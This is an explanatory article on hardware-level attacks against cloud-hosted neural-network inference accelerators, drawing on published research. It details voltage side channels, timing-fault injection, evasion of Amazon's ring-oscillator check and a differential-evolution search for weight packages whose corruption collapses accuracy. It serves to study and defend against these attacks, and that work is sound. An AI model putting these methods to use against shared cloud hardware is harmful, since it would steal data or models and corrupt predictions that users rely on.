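# Hardware-level attacks on deep learning services and cloud-hosted inference accelerators

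## How cloud inference is hosted and who can attack its hardware

In deep learning as a service, also called machine learning as a service, a company sells access to neural networks that run on its hardware. A customer sends an image or text over the internet and gets back a prediction. An inference accelerator in a data centre computes the prediction. The accelerator is a chip, or a circuit loaded onto a chip, designed to run trained neural networks quickly.

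Hardware-level attacks exploit the physical behavior of the accelerator. For instance, two circuits that share a power supply slightly disturb each other's voltage, and a memory cell can lose its value when a program repeatedly accesses nearby cells. An attacker may be able to use such effects to make a neural network give wrong answers, to infer what its users sent, or to copy the network. How practical these attacks are depends first on who else can access the hardware, which varies considerably between types of cloud service.

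### Inference, weights and accelerators

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine its outputs. Inference means running the trained network on a new input without changing the weights. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) uses an image classifier called VGG-19 as its example. VGG-19 takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Sixteen of its layers are convolutions, which slide 3-by-3 grids of weights across the picture or the previous layer's output, multiplying and adding at every position. Three more layers combine the results into scores for 1,000 possible labels.

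An accelerator is fast because it does many of these multiplications at once, but it also has to move a lot of data. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) explain in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that the weights and intermediate results usually don't fit on the chip. The accelerator therefore keeps them in separate memory chips and fetches them when it needs them, typically one layer at a time. Each weight travels from a memory chip across a bus to an on-chip buffer and then to a multiplier, and in principle an attacker could target it at any of those points.

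Most accelerators, including graphics processors (GPUs), have circuits fixed at the factory. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022) describes its basic structure as an array of small logic blocks with programmable switches between them. Each block contains lookup tables and flip-flops. A lookup table is a small memory that stores a logical function's output for every combination of inputs, so changing its contents changes the function it computes. A flip-flop stores one bit.

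Arithmetic built only from lookup tables would be slow and bulky, so manufacturers add ready-made multiplier blocks (DSP slices) and blocks of on-chip memory. *Now Available*, the launch announcement for Amazon's current FPGA cloud machines, lists 2.85 million logic cells and 9,024 DSP slices per chip, enough for up to 28 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Each chip sits on a card with 16 GiB of high-bandwidth memory and 64 GiB of ordinary memory.

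To use an FPGA, a designer writes a description of a circuit. Software translates the description into gates, places each one on the chip, routes the wires, and writes out a bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA with that circuit. The designer can steer this process, for example by confining a design to one region of the chip or forcing a connection through particular channels (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020, *SoK*). This control has legitimate uses, but it also lets a customer build things that cannot be built in software, such as a sensor for the chip's supply voltage or a circuit whose only function is to waste power.

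### Two kinds of victim

Cloud companies sell the use of FPGAs in two ways, and the victims of an attack differ between them. In the first, which Zeitouni and colleagues call acceleration as a service, the provider chooses the circuit on the chip and customers only use the finished function. The historical example is Microsoft's Catapult project, which the company described in 2014. It put an FPGA beside every server node in Microsoft's data centres, at first to speed up web search. Brainwave followed in 2017 as an inference engine on the same kind of hardware. *Neighbors From Hell* (Boutros, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single Brainwave chip ran a set of benchmark models in under 4 milliseconds each, with up to 8.6 times less delay than GPUs of the same generation. Outsiders could send requests to those chips but could not load circuits onto them.

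A company that sells predictions today most likely runs its models on GPUs. Its customers cannot directly access the circuitry, but they may share memory chips or other parts of a server with other customers.

The other kind of victim rents the FPGA itself and loads its own accelerator onto it, an arrangement known as FPGA as a service. The circuit may be proprietary too, which would give the victim another secret to protect. The provider also lets every other customer who rents there design hardware.

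*Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) points out that a customer who rents part of an FPGA may use it to sell predictions to the public. The attacker in that paper runs a circuit beside the victim's on the same chip and also signs up as an ordinary user of the victim's service to see the outputs. Alibaba, in effect, rents from itself. A case study by AMD, which makes the chips, describes Alibaba Cloud using its own FPGA service to check tens of millions of images a day for harmful or unwanted text.

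### Shell, role and tenancy

A customer who rents an FPGA can use most of the chip, but the provider reserves part of it for the shell, fixed circuitry that connects the chip to the host computer, memory and network. The customer's circuit goes into a region called the role. Boutros and colleagues trace both terms to the Catapult project. This arrangement relies on partial reconfiguration, which rewrites one region of the chip while the rest keeps running.

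Amazon calls the provider's circuitry on the FPGA the "Shell" and the customer's design "Custom Logic". According to AWS's developer documentation for its F2 machines, the current shell leaves 88% of the FPGA's resources to the customer. The shell and the customer's design together form an image that the customer can load onto any F2 card they are renting. So even a customer who is alone on the chip shares it with the provider's circuitry.

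A tenant is a customer renting cloud hardware. The literature uses "multi-tenant" for more than one arrangement, which causes some confusion:

- Single tenancy gives the whole FPGA to one customer for as long as the rental lasts.
- Use in turn (temporal sharing) means that different customers have the same device, or the same accelerator on it, at different times. Single-tenant rentals become use in turn as soon as one customer leaves and the next arrives.
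- Simultaneous sharing (spatial sharing) puts several customers' circuits into separate roles on one chip at the same moment. Each customer is then a co-tenant of the others.

Amazon's F1 and F2 machines give each FPGA to one customer at a time. AWS said F1's FPGAs were "dedicated to the instance", meaning to one rented virtual machine. Etim and colleagues, who study attacks between co-tenants, acknowledge in 2026 that their threat model is "not yet directly realizable on these commercial offerings". Simultaneous sharing is a research setting, so attacks that require it do not apply to the FPGA services Amazon sells.

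Researchers study FPGA sharing anyway because it would make economic sense. A small accelerator leaves much of a large FPGA idle, and academic designs already fit up to four roles on one device. Ahmed and colleagues say that providers have held back because of security and privacy concerns. If they are right, research on these attacks is part of the reason commercial providers don't offer the shared FPGAs that the attacks require.

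A customer who has an FPGA to themselves may still share the server, because AWS lets several customer accounts use one physical machine unless a customer requests a dedicated one, according to its *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*. F2 instances come with one, two or eight FPGAs, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* lists 24 virtual processors for the one-FPGA size and 192 for the eight-FPGA size. Those proportions suggest that up to eight different customers could each be renting one FPGA in the same server.

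### What providers offer now

Amazon began selling F2 instances in December 2024, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available* (2025) announced their expansion to Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada. Amazon advertises them mostly for genomics, video, networking and data analytics. The product page doesn't list neural network inference as a use case, although nothing prevents customers from running it.

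Microsoft is leaving the market for rented FPGA machines. It entered in 2021 with machines intended for inference, among other uses (*New NPv1 virtual machines are now generally available*, 2021). Microsoft's current documentation says that these machines will stop working after May 31, 2027, and that customers have been unable to buy new long-term reservations since April 2, 2026. It recommends only GPU machines as replacements.

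Alibaba Cloud launched its large F3 FPGA instances in May 2018, and its documentation still listed FPGA as a Service next to its GPU rentals in January 2025.

In 2020, Rakin and colleagues expected simultaneous sharing to become possible as the FPGA cloud matured. Six years later, Etim and colleagues say much the same and add that providers are exploring shared models. They may be right, but one of the largest providers has since entered the business and decided to leave it, so the expectation deserves less confidence now than it did in 2020.

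### What there is to steal or spoil

In security, confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it, and integrity means preventing unauthorised changes to data and computation. Both apply to a user's inputs, the model's weights and the accelerator's design.

Inputs can be medical scans or identity documents. Encryption protects them on the way to the data centre and in storage, but the accelerator normally computes on decrypted data, because methods for computing on encrypted data still require a great deal of computation. An attacker can do harm without recovering the whole image. Etim and colleagues give the example of a medical service, where learning only that a scan belongs to the class "malignant" is a serious breach. Changing the input as it passes through the hardware violates its integrity, because the network's output is then based on data the user did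 not send.

The weights are valuable because training takes proprietary data and a great deal of computing, and anyone who steals them gets a working copy of the product. Altering the weights can harm users more than stealing them. Lee and colleagues cite work in which small changes to a model's parameters dramatically changed its predictions. The accelerator's design is also a trade secret, and knowing it makes attacks on the inputs and weights easier. If someone tampers with the design before it runs, none of its output can be trusted.

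An attacker can also target availability by crashing the device or slowing it down. The owner will notice a crash, but may take a long time to notice that a running service sometimes returns wrong answers.

Several better-known attacks have the same aims but do not touch the hardware. An adversarial input is an image or text that an attacker has altered so that the network misjudges it, even though the chip computes correctly. In model extraction, an attacker copies a network by sending it many queries and learning from the replies. Both attacks use the service's normal interface, so a perfectly isolated chip would not stop them. An intruder who takes over the host computer's operating system can read the data before the accelerator receives it, without needing a hardware attack. These categories overlap somewhat, since a hardware fault can give an attacker access to the operating system,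 and Rakin and colleagues' attacker uses ordinary queries to choose which weights to disturb.

### The attackers and what they know

The people who might attempt a hardware-level attack differ mainly in what they can load or touch.

| Attacker | What they can do | What they share with the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | Send inputs, read predictions, time the replies | The running service |
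| Co-tenant | Run a circuit of their own on the same FPGA at the same time | Power supply, wiring, channels to memory |
| Earlier or later tenant | Run a circuit on the same FPGA before or after the victim | Whatever physical traces outlast a rental |
| Supplier of a circuit | Hide extra logic in a component that the victim loads | The victim's own role |
| Operator with physical access | Probe buses, remove memory chips, attach instruments | The whole machine |

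The paying customer is the weakest of these attackers and by far the most common. FPGA research focuses mostly on the co-tenant, because the provider's logical isolation between roles does not isolate them electrically. The supplier is easy to overlook. Amazon lets developers share FPGA images with other accounts or publish them on its marketplace, so a customer may well be running a circuit that they did not design and cannot easily inspect. Malicious logic hidden in such a circuit is called a hardware trojan, and a carefully designed one acts so rarely that normal testing misses it.

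Some attacks require physical access to the hardware. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who remove a memory module and read it in another machine before its contents fade, tap the bus between memory and accelerator, or strip a chip layer by layer to recover its layout. Cloud customers cannot do any of this, but the provider's own staff might. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator, exist largely because of this insider risk.

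Papers also classify attackers as white-box or black-box by what they know, but the terms can refer to knowledge of the model or of the circuit. Rakin and colleagues use them for the model. Their white-box attacker knows its architecture and weights, while their black-box attacker has only some sample data and the outputs that the service returns. Boutros and colleagues also use "white-box" for an attack that picks up signals from a neighbour's long wires, because the attacker must know where those wires run in the circuit and place a sensor right beside them.

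An attack can be black-box in one sense but not the other. Rakin and colleagues' black-box attacker knows nothing about the weights' values but must know whether the data crossing the memory channel at a given moment are weights or inputs. Etim and colleagues assume that the victim's architecture is public or that the attacker has already reverse-engineered it, and their attack works better if the attacker also knows how the circuit schedules its multiplications. These assumptions are reasonable when the victim loads a standard open-source design. If the accelerator is proprietary, the attacker would first need a separate attack to learn these details.

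### The argument in four premises

The claim that cloud inference is open to hardware-level attack depends on four premises, which must all hold for the same attacker and the same service.

1. **The attacker shares something physical with the victim.** On Amazon's FPGAs this is false today for co-tenants on one chip. It may be true for customers who use the same chip in turn, or who rent different devices in one server.

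2. **The shared part carries a signal or a disturbance.** Sharing a building is harmless. Sharing a power supply is not obviously so, because a sudden draw of current in one place lowers the voltage in another, but the size and reach of the effect are matters for measurement.

3. **The effect is strong enough to matter on a real accelerator.** Much of the early work targeted encryption circuits, which hide a key of 128 or 256 bits. A neural network has vastly more to recover, and its accelerator runs many multiplications at once, so that their signals mix. Faults are no simpler: Rakin and colleagues hijacked a network's predictions by disturbing the voltage, while Boutros and colleagues, in the same year and on a different chip, found no loss of accuracy as long as the victim ran at its safe clock speed.

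4. **Existing protections leave room for it.** Amazon already rejects circuits that contain a certain kind of loop, common in designs that waste power. Boutros and colleagues built power-wasting circuits without the loop, which such a check would pass. Other defences include encryption and changes to the accelerator itself, and each of them has a cost in speed or chip area that a provider may or may not be willing to pay.

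## The shared power supply as a connection between tenants

Two customers' circuits on the same FPGA draw current from the same supply, even when no data wire connects them. When one circuit becomes much more active, the voltage dips slightly for everything nearby, and digital logic runs slower at a lower voltage. According to Zeitouni and colleagues, most remote physical attacks on shared FPGAs depend on this common supply and on each customer's freedom to load any circuit they like.

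### From current to voltage

A chip's power distribution network consists of the regulators, capacitors and wires that supply voltage to every part of it. A regulator on the circuit board holds the voltage at a fixed level. From there, current flows through the board and the chip's package into a grid of fine metal wires on the chip itself. All this metal impedes the current a little, so the voltage at a circuit is slightly lower than the voltage at the regulator. Boutros and colleagues give the difference as:

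voltage drop = current × impedance

Impedance is the network's total opposition to current, and it depends on how quickly the current changes. Engineers often split the drop into two parts:

voltage drop = I × R + L × dI/dt

The steady part, I × R, is the current multiplied by the resistance, and it lasts as long as the current flows. The transient part, L × dI/dt, appears only while the current is changing. It is the inductance, a conductor's tendency to oppose changes in current, multiplied by the rate at which the current changes.

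The faster the current changes, the larger the transient drop. Suppose, for illustration, that the inductance is 10 picohenries and a circuit's current jumps by 10 amperes. The drop is 10 millivolts if the jump takes 10 nanoseconds, but only 0.1 millivolts if it takes a microsecond.

Capacitors on the board and the chip store charge and release it quickly to meet part of a sudden demand for current. They help less at points farther away, so the size of the voltage drop varies across the chip. Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori (2018) note in *FPGAhammer* that transient drops have become more important than steady ones as transistors have shrunk.

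An attacker who wants a large voltage drop therefore needs a circuit that draws a lot of current, and must switch it on and off abruptly. Ordinary computation causes much smaller drops, but their size depends on the data. Digital logic uses most of its power when a wire changes between 0 and 1, because each change charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. Etim and colleagues explain that multiplying by a number with a high Hamming weight (many 1 bits) tends to cause more of these changes and so draws more current.

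### Why a lower voltage can cause errors

A logic gate changes its output by charging or discharging the wire it drives. At a lower voltage, its transistors pass less current, so the change takes longer. The gate still produces the right output, but may do so too late.

A clock sets the deadline. At each tick, flip-flops store the values on their inputs and release them into the logic that follows. The results have to reach the next flip-flops before the next tick. Boutros and colleagues' timing condition is, in words:

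clock period ≥ register delay + longest logic path + setup time + skew

- The register delay is the time a flip-flop takes to output its stored value after a tick.
- The longest logic path is the slowest route through gates and wires from one flip-flop to another.
- The setup time is how long a value must be stable before a flip-flop can store it reliably.
- Skew allows for the tick reaching different flip-flops at slightly different moments.

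If a voltage drop slows the logic path until the right-hand side exceeds the clock period, the flip-flop can store a wrong value, which is called a timing fault.

Design software leaves a safety margin for ageing and for differences between individual chips. On a new Stratix 10, a large Intel FPGA, Boutros and colleagues measured margins of 5% to 21% of the longest path's delay, with an average of 13%. At a clock speed of 200 MHz, the period is 5 nanoseconds, so a circuit with a 13% margin has a slowest path of about 4.42 nanoseconds, including the register delay, setup time and skew. A voltage drop that slows this circuit by 13% uses up the margin, and any further slowing risks a fault. A 5% margin at the same clock speed is less than a quarter of a nanosecond. Boutros and colleagues expect margins to shrink as chips age.

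The attack's success therefore depends heavily on the victim's clock speed. On one small board, Krautter and colleagues gave the attacker half the logic and ran the victim's encryption circuit at various speeds. They could not cause faults at 142 MHz, but the fault rate climbed steeply between 145 and 151 MHz. The design software had rated this set of circuits as safe only on chips from the fast end of the manufacturing range, so the victim had less timing margin than a careful designer would leave.

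### Reading the voltage

A tenant can use the shared power supply to observe a neighbour's activity or to disturb it. To observe it without physical access to the chip, the tenant can build a circuit that measures delay and infer the voltage from that.

The simplest such circuit is a ring oscillator, a loop containing an odd number of inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. With a single inverter, an output of 1 travels back to the input and makes the output 0. That 0 travels back and makes the output 1 again, and this repeats for as long as the loop is on. On the Intel chip that Krautter and colleagues used, one trip takes at most about 0.3 nanoseconds, so the output flips more than three billion times a second. A lower voltage makes each trip take longer, so the attacker can estimate the average voltage over a fixed time by counting the oscillations during it.

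However, the count takes time to build up. A full oscillation takes two trips around the loop, or about 0.6 nanoseconds. Over a microsecond, a 1% slowdown reduces the count from about 1,667 to 1,650, which is easy to detect. Over 10 nanoseconds, the oscillator completes only 16 or 17 cycles, and the same slowdown changes the count by less than one-fifth of a cycle. A simple ring oscillator is therefore better at tracking slow changes than at distinguishing one clock cycle from the next.

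A time-to-digital converter is faster. It works like this:

1. At a clock tick, the sensor sends a signal into a chain of delay elements. Designers often use the carry chain, the fast wiring that an FPGA provides for carrying digits in addition.
2. After a short, fixed time, a second clock edge makes a row of flip-flops record the state of every element at once.
3. Elements that the signal has already passed read 1 and the rest read 0, so the record is a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s.
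4. The sensor counts the 1s. At a lower voltage the signal travels less far in the fixed time, and the count falls.

This gives a new reading every clock cycle, or every 5 nanoseconds at 200 MHz. The designer adjusts the interval between the two clock edges so that the signal normally stops partway along the chain, leaving room for the count to rise or fall. *DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021), a later attack on a neural network, used a 128-bit chain that gave a count of about 90 at normal voltage.

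Both sensors are small. Etim and colleagues' converter used less than 7% of the logic on a modest chip. They caution that a sensor that needs little logic will not necessarily pick up a useful signal, because signal strength also depends on where the sensor sits and how the power network couples it to the victim.

### Recovering encryption keys from the readings

Researchers first tested this link on encryption circuits, where success is easy to judge because the attacker either recovers the key or doesn't. The usual targets are AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, and RSA, a public-key system.

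An attacker can rarely read a key directly from a voltage trace, the series of sensor readings taken during one encryption, so attackers commonly use correlation power analysis. The attacker records traces for many encryptions whose inputs or outputs they know, then works out the key one byte at a time. For each of the 256 possible values of a byte, they calculate an intermediate result of the cipher and predict how much current it would draw, for example from its Hamming weight. The predictions for the correct value should match the readings best. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, so the attacker tests 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸ complete keys. Averaging over many traces reduces the noise from everything else on the chip.

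In *An Inside Job* (2018), Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues placed delay sensors on the same FPGA as an AES encryption circuit, with no signal connection between them, and recovered the circuit's key. In the same year, Zhao and Suh extracted an RSA key using ring oscillators. According to Krautter and colleagues, these slower sensors were good enough to attack a simple version of RSA running as software on a processor that shared the chip with the FPGA logic, so the victim need not be an FPGA circuit. Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues also extended power analysis to separate chips on one circuit board in *Remote Inter-Chip Power Analysis Side-Channel Attacks at Board-Level* (2018).

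These attacks can require a lot of data. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an experiment on a Lattice FPGA in which Gnad and colleagues recovered roughly half the bytes of an AES key from up to 100,000 traces, gathered in under three hours. If the key has 128 bits, about 2⁶⁴ possibilities remain.

Most of this work used development boards, but researchers have also recovered an AES key on an Amazon F1 machine, so the signal is evidently readable on data-centre hardware. They had loaded the target circuit themselves and did not need to share the chip with another customer, which Amazon would not have allowed.

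An encryption key is an unusually favourable target because it is short and because it stays the same, which lets the attacker collect traces for as long as the victim uses it. A neural network's input may pass through the accelerator only once, so the attacker has much less chance to average away noise.

### Disturbing the voltage

An attacker can disturb a neighbour with a circuit that wastes power. The classic design is a large array of ring oscillators. Each one draws little current, but thousands of them flipping billions of times a second draw enough to lower the supply voltage. Turning the whole array on at once adds a sharp, brief drop to this steady one. In earlier experiments that Krautter and colleagues describe, the voltage fell rapidly and took about 50 microseconds to recover. Switching the array on and off repeatedly made the drop considerably deeper.

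Some later attacks avoid these loops, which Amazon rejects, and use other circuits with a lot of switching activity.

Krautter and colleagues used an oscillator array to extract AES keys on small boards with an Intel Cyclone V chip. The attacker and the victim occupied separate regions of the chip. The AES circuit ran at 111 MHz, which was within the limit that the design software calculated for the worst conditions it modelled. The attacker had to be able to request encryptions and see the results.

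Their method, differential fault analysis, compares two encryptions of the same text, one correct and one faulty. AES with a 128-bit key processes data in ten rounds. If a fault changes a single byte just before the ninth round, the error spreads to exactly four bytes of the output. The changes in those bytes rule out most candidates for four bytes of the last round's key. Two such pairs usually leave one candidate, so eight pairs are usually enough to find all 16 bytes, from which the attacker can calculate the original key. The pattern of wrong bytes also helps the attacker recognise and discard faults that came too early or too late.

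Krautter and colleagues tried 5,000 random keys on each of three boards and recovered between 88% and 96% of them outright. Collecting enough faults took about 18,000 encryption requests on average, or 2.3 seconds. The attacker's circuit needed 35% to 45% of the chip's lookup tables, far more than a sensor needs. Beyond a certain size, enlarging the circuit caused more faults but fewer useful ones, because the faults began to corrupt several bytes or rounds at once.

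Stronger disturbances can crash the chip. In an earlier study by Gnad, Oboril and Tahoori, arrays using about 12% of the logic crashed several FPGAs before any timing faults appeared in properly designed circuits. Boutros and colleagues cite an attack that crashed a Xilinx Alveo data-centre card using 15% of its resources. An attacker who wants wrong answers from a working service needs a disturbance strong enough to cause faults but too weak to crash the chip, and this range differs from chip to chip. Krautter and colleagues tested five boards from three manufacturers and caused faults in circuits with safe timing on four of them. On the fifth, a Xilinx board, they succeeded only when the victim's clock was too fast for its design. They suspect they hadn't found the right settings for it.

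Distance within a chip offers limited protection. Boutros and colleagues mention an experiment on another Cyclone V in which oscillators caused errors in simple adders 42 columns away from the centre of the attacking circuit. *FPGA-to-CPU Undervolting Attacks* demonstrates that, on a chip combining an FPGA and a processor, FPGA logic can lower the shared voltage enough to make software on the processor compute wrong results.

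In their Lattice experiment, Gnad and colleagues used the shared supply both to read the AES circuit's activity and to cause timing faults in it by switching oscillators on and off. A single tenant could do both, using a sensor to time the disturbance.

### Crosstalk between long wires

Circuits on an FPGA can affect each other through long wires that run side by side, as well as through the shared power supply. The value on one wire slightly changes how fast a signal travels along its neighbour, so an attacker who controls the neighbouring wire can measure that delay and infer the victim's data. Boutros and colleagues cite work that extracted an AES key this way, and a follow-up that found the leak in three generations of FPGA chips.

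Crosstalk reveals the value on one wire, while a voltage sensor measures the combined activity of many circuits. But a crosstalk sensor has to be right beside the victim's wire, so a provider could prevent the attack by leaving an unused strip between roles. The strip would not stop a voltage drop from spreading, because the power grid continues underneath it.

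## Causing wrong predictions with voltage drops

Neural networks are harder to disrupt than ciphers. In AES, one wrong step almost always changes the encrypted output, and Krautter and colleagues needed only a few such errors to recover a key. An image classifier adds up thousands of products to score each label, then reports the label with the highest score. One wrong product rarely changes which label scores highest. An attacker who wants wrong predictions therefore has to cause many errors or find the few places where a single error does serious damage.

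### Faults in arithmetic and faults in weights

When a voltage drop keeps a multiplier from finishing before the clock edge, the flip-flops after it store a wrong product. The network uses that product once. If the voltage has recovered by the next clock cycle, the next product is correct.

A voltage drop can also corrupt a weight while the accelerator is copying it from a memory chip into an on-chip buffer. The multipliers then work correctly but use the wrong value until the accelerator reloads the weight. In the first layer of VGG-19, each 3-by-3 grid of weights is applied at 224 × 224 positions, so one corrupted weight spoils about 50,000 multiplications per picture, compared with one for an arithmetic fault.

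How long the wrong weight lasts depends on the accelerator's design. An accelerator that fetches its weights layer by layer usually fetches them again for the next picture, so the attacker has to repeat the disturbance each time but also gets another chance. An accelerator that loads all its weights at start-up and keeps them on the chip would hold a wrong weight until somebody reloaded it. However, the attacker would have to cause the disturbance during start-up, and probably wouldn't know when that was coming.

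Language models store intermediate results for the earlier words of a conversation and reuse them for each new word, so a passing arithmetic fault can leave a wrong value that affects the rest of the reply. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) caused both passing and lasting faults in language models with about a billion weights, but they had physical access to the device and did not rely on a shared power supply.

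An attacker can also disturb the loading of the circuit itself. In *FLARE* (2025), brief voltage drops during partial reconfiguration sent one customer's bitstream to another customer's region of the FPGA. The fault remained after the attack ended, so the attacker did not need to keep wasting power, which a voltage monitor might have detected.

### How much error a network tolerates

Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits gives the label "7" a score of 8.1 and the label "1" a score of 5.3. Faults change the prediction only if they shift the difference between the two scores by more than 2.8. Whether a single fault can do that depends largely on which bit of a number it changes. In an 8-bit whole number, the lowest bit is worth 1 and the highest is worth 128.

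Some engineers deliberately lower an accelerator's voltage to save energy, because the network can tolerate the resulting errors. *NANI* (2025) describes an FPGA accelerator that used 33% less energy this way, with a negligible loss of accuracy on normal images. The errors also helped it classify adversarial inputs correctly.

In *Faults That Fortify* (2026), Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues repeated a multiplication a billion times on an Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU at the lowest voltage at which it remained stable, then compared the results bit by bit with those at normal voltage. Nearly all the wrong bits were in the mantissa, the part of a number that holds its fine detail, and a trained network was almost exactly as accurate as at normal voltage. They could also train small image classifiers at 0.806 volts instead of the normal 1.031.

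*CREATE* (2026) simulates a grid of 8-bit multipliers and 24-bit adders at reduced voltage and finds frequent errors in the high bits, where they do the most damage. The high bits of a sum depend on carries from the bits below them, just as the leading digit changes last when you add 1 to 9,999 by hand. They therefore take longest to settle, and when lower voltage slows the circuit, they are the first to be wrong at the end of a clock cycle.

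The two results are probably compatible. Omidi and colleagues kept their GPU at a steady voltage where it still ran reliably, whereas an attacker's voltage drop is sudden and can take the voltage lower. GPUs also often use a different number format from the simulated circuit.

The damage also depends heavily on which values the faults hit. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) caused faults in GPUs by changing the voltage or clock speed through the driver software. Random faults on one GPU reduced the accuracy of four small image classifiers by only 1.9% to 6.8%. When they instead searched for the intermediate values that most affected the answer and timed the faults to hit those, accuracy fell by an average of 64.5% across three GPUs. The search used gradients, which measure how much a small change in each value affects the result. Calculating them requires a copy of the network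 or something close to it.

The attack by Qiu and colleagues also requires control of the GPU's driver, which a dishonest operator might have but an ordinary customer would not. Some vendors have since disabled the software controls for voltage and frequency, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). A co-tenant on an FPGA has no such controls and must disturb the voltage indirectly.

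### Timing the drops to a layer

In the DeepStrike attack, Luo and colleagues assumed a co-tenant who knew nothing about the victim's network and could not see its inputs or outputs. Such an attacker cannot pick out a sensitive weight, but can use a delay sensor to tell layers apart by how much current they draw and choose which one to disturb.

One trial ran two convolution layers and a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value from each small patch of the picture. The convolutions disturbed the voltage much more than the pooling did, and the sensor returned to its resting count between layers. An attacker can record this pattern during ordinary use to learn how long each layer takes. During the attack, a detector senses when the network starts running, and a stored schedule turns on the power-wasting circuit during the chosen layer.

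The victim was LeNet-5, a very small network by current standards, running on a PYNQ-Z1 development board. The network has two convolution layers, a pooling layer and two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. It classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with 10,000 test images. The power-wasting circuit occupied 15.03% of the chip's logic, and each voltage drop lasted 10 nanoseconds.

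Without interference, the accelerator identified 96.17% of the digits. The most damaging attack caused 4,500 voltage drops during the second convolution layer and lowered accuracy by 14%, to between 82% and 83%. That is a modest effect for so many drops, all of which apparently had to occur while the accelerator processed a single image.

Luo and colleagues compared this with the same number of drops at random moments during the run. The random drops did less harm than drops aimed at any of the layers, so the sensor evidently helps. It is hard to say how much, because they show the difference only on a graph and give no figure for it.

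The layers also differed in how easily they failed. The second convolution layer is larger than the first and takes longer to run, which leaves time for more voltage drops. The first fully connected layer runs longest of all, but the same number of drops reduced accuracy much less there.

To find out why, Luo and colleagues tested the chip's multiplier blocks separately. They fed in 10,000 random inputs and switched on the attacker's power-wasting circuit for one clock cycle during each calculation. With 24,000 power-wasting cells, nearly every result was wrong, even though the circuit was far from the multipliers and the design software had reported no timing problem. Some of the wrong results had no obvious pattern. In the others, the block was late, so its output was the correct answer to the previous calculation.

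A late result does less harm in a long sum. Suppose a layer should add 3, 5, 2 and 4 to get 14. If the second product is late, the adder counts the first one twice and gets 3 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 12. The fully connected layer consists mostly of sums of hundreds of products, in which an error like this is relatively small. Convolution layers involve many more multiplications, so they may have more of the random errors. This explanation seems plausible, although Luo and colleagues observed the two kinds of error in isolated multipliers, not inside the running network.

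Another reason multiplier blocks are an easy target is that designers often run them at twice the clock speed of the surrounding logic to increase throughput, which leaves less spare time in each cycle.

### Corrupting weights on their way from memory

In their Deep-Dup experiments, Rakin and colleagues attacked the transfer of weights from memory to the accelerator. The memory sends one package of weights per clock cycle, each containing as many weights as the channel can carry at once. If the memory is sending packages A, B and C, a voltage drop can delay B while the clock circuitry, which has a separate supply, keeps its normal pace. The receiver reads B on time, but B is still on the wires at the next read, so the receiver reads it again in place of C. The accelerator then stores A, B, B and calculates with the wrong weights.

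A delay sensor shows when these transfers happen, because moving weights disturbs the voltage much less than calculating with them. The attacker still has to choose which packages to spoil, and random choices have almost no effect. On VGG-11, an image classifier with 132 million weights, 100 randomly chosen duplications lowered accuracy from 90.23% to 90.04%. 77 well-chosen duplications lowered it to about 11%, hardly better than guessing among the ten labels.

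The search for damaging packages tries to maximise the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are:

loss = L(f(x; Ŵ), t)

Here x is a batch of sample inputs, t is the set of correct answers, Ŵ is the set of weights after the duplications, and f is the network's output. The attacker uses samples from every class to make the service fail in general, or samples from only one class, such as pictures of ostriches, to make it fail on that class.

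The method, differential evolution, works by trial and error:

1. It starts with a random set of packages and measures how much the loss rises when each one is duplicated.
2. It combines the positions of existing candidates to propose new ones, and keeps a new one if it does more damage.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, it adds the most damaging package to the list of targets.
4. It repeats the search with that package already spoiled, until the attack has reached its goal.

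A white-box attacker can do all this offline on a copy of the network. A black-box attacker has to test each candidate on the victim's service, by causing the voltage drop during a query and reading the returned scores. The method works in both cases because it needs scores rather than gradients. A service that returned only the winning label would therefore give the attacker much less information.

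The black-box search is slow. Rakin and colleagues used 100 rounds for each package, and their accelerator took 0.588 seconds per image on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Finding 26 packages would take at least 25 minutes if each trial used one image, and more than ten hours if each used 25.

The prototype used a ZCU104, an evaluation board whose chip belongs to the same family as those in Amazon's older F1 machines. The power-wasting circuits took up 13.38% of the chip. In a separate test, while an object-detection network was running, 84.84% of the attempted duplications succeeded with ring oscillators and 58.91% with a modified circuit that passes the usual check for loops. To avoid crashing the board, the attack limited each burst to 50 nanoseconds and left at least 600 nanoseconds between bursts.

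The classifiers in the table below sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. YOLOv2 finds and labels objects in a picture, and a perfect detection score is 1.

| Network | Attacker | Goal | Packages duplicated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | White-box | Fail on ostriches | 20 | Every ostrich misclassified; overall accuracy fell from 72.97% to 30.57% |
| ResNet-50 | Black-box | Fail on ostriches | 26 | Every ostrich misclassified; overall accuracy fell from 72.97% to 46.96% |
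| ResNet-50 | White-box | Fail on everything | 175 | Accuracy fell from 72.97% to 0.19% |
| MobileNetV2 | White-box | Fail on everything | 1 | Accuracy fell from 70.79% to 0.19% |
| YOLOv2 | Black-box | Fail on everything | 30 | Detection score fell from 0.428 to 0.06 |

Rakin and colleagues measured the black-box results on the board. The white-box numbers are the best of three attempts, so a typical attack would need somewhat more packages. The attack on YOLOv2 was weaker with the circuit that passes the loop check, taking 63 packages and lowering the detection score only to 0.14.

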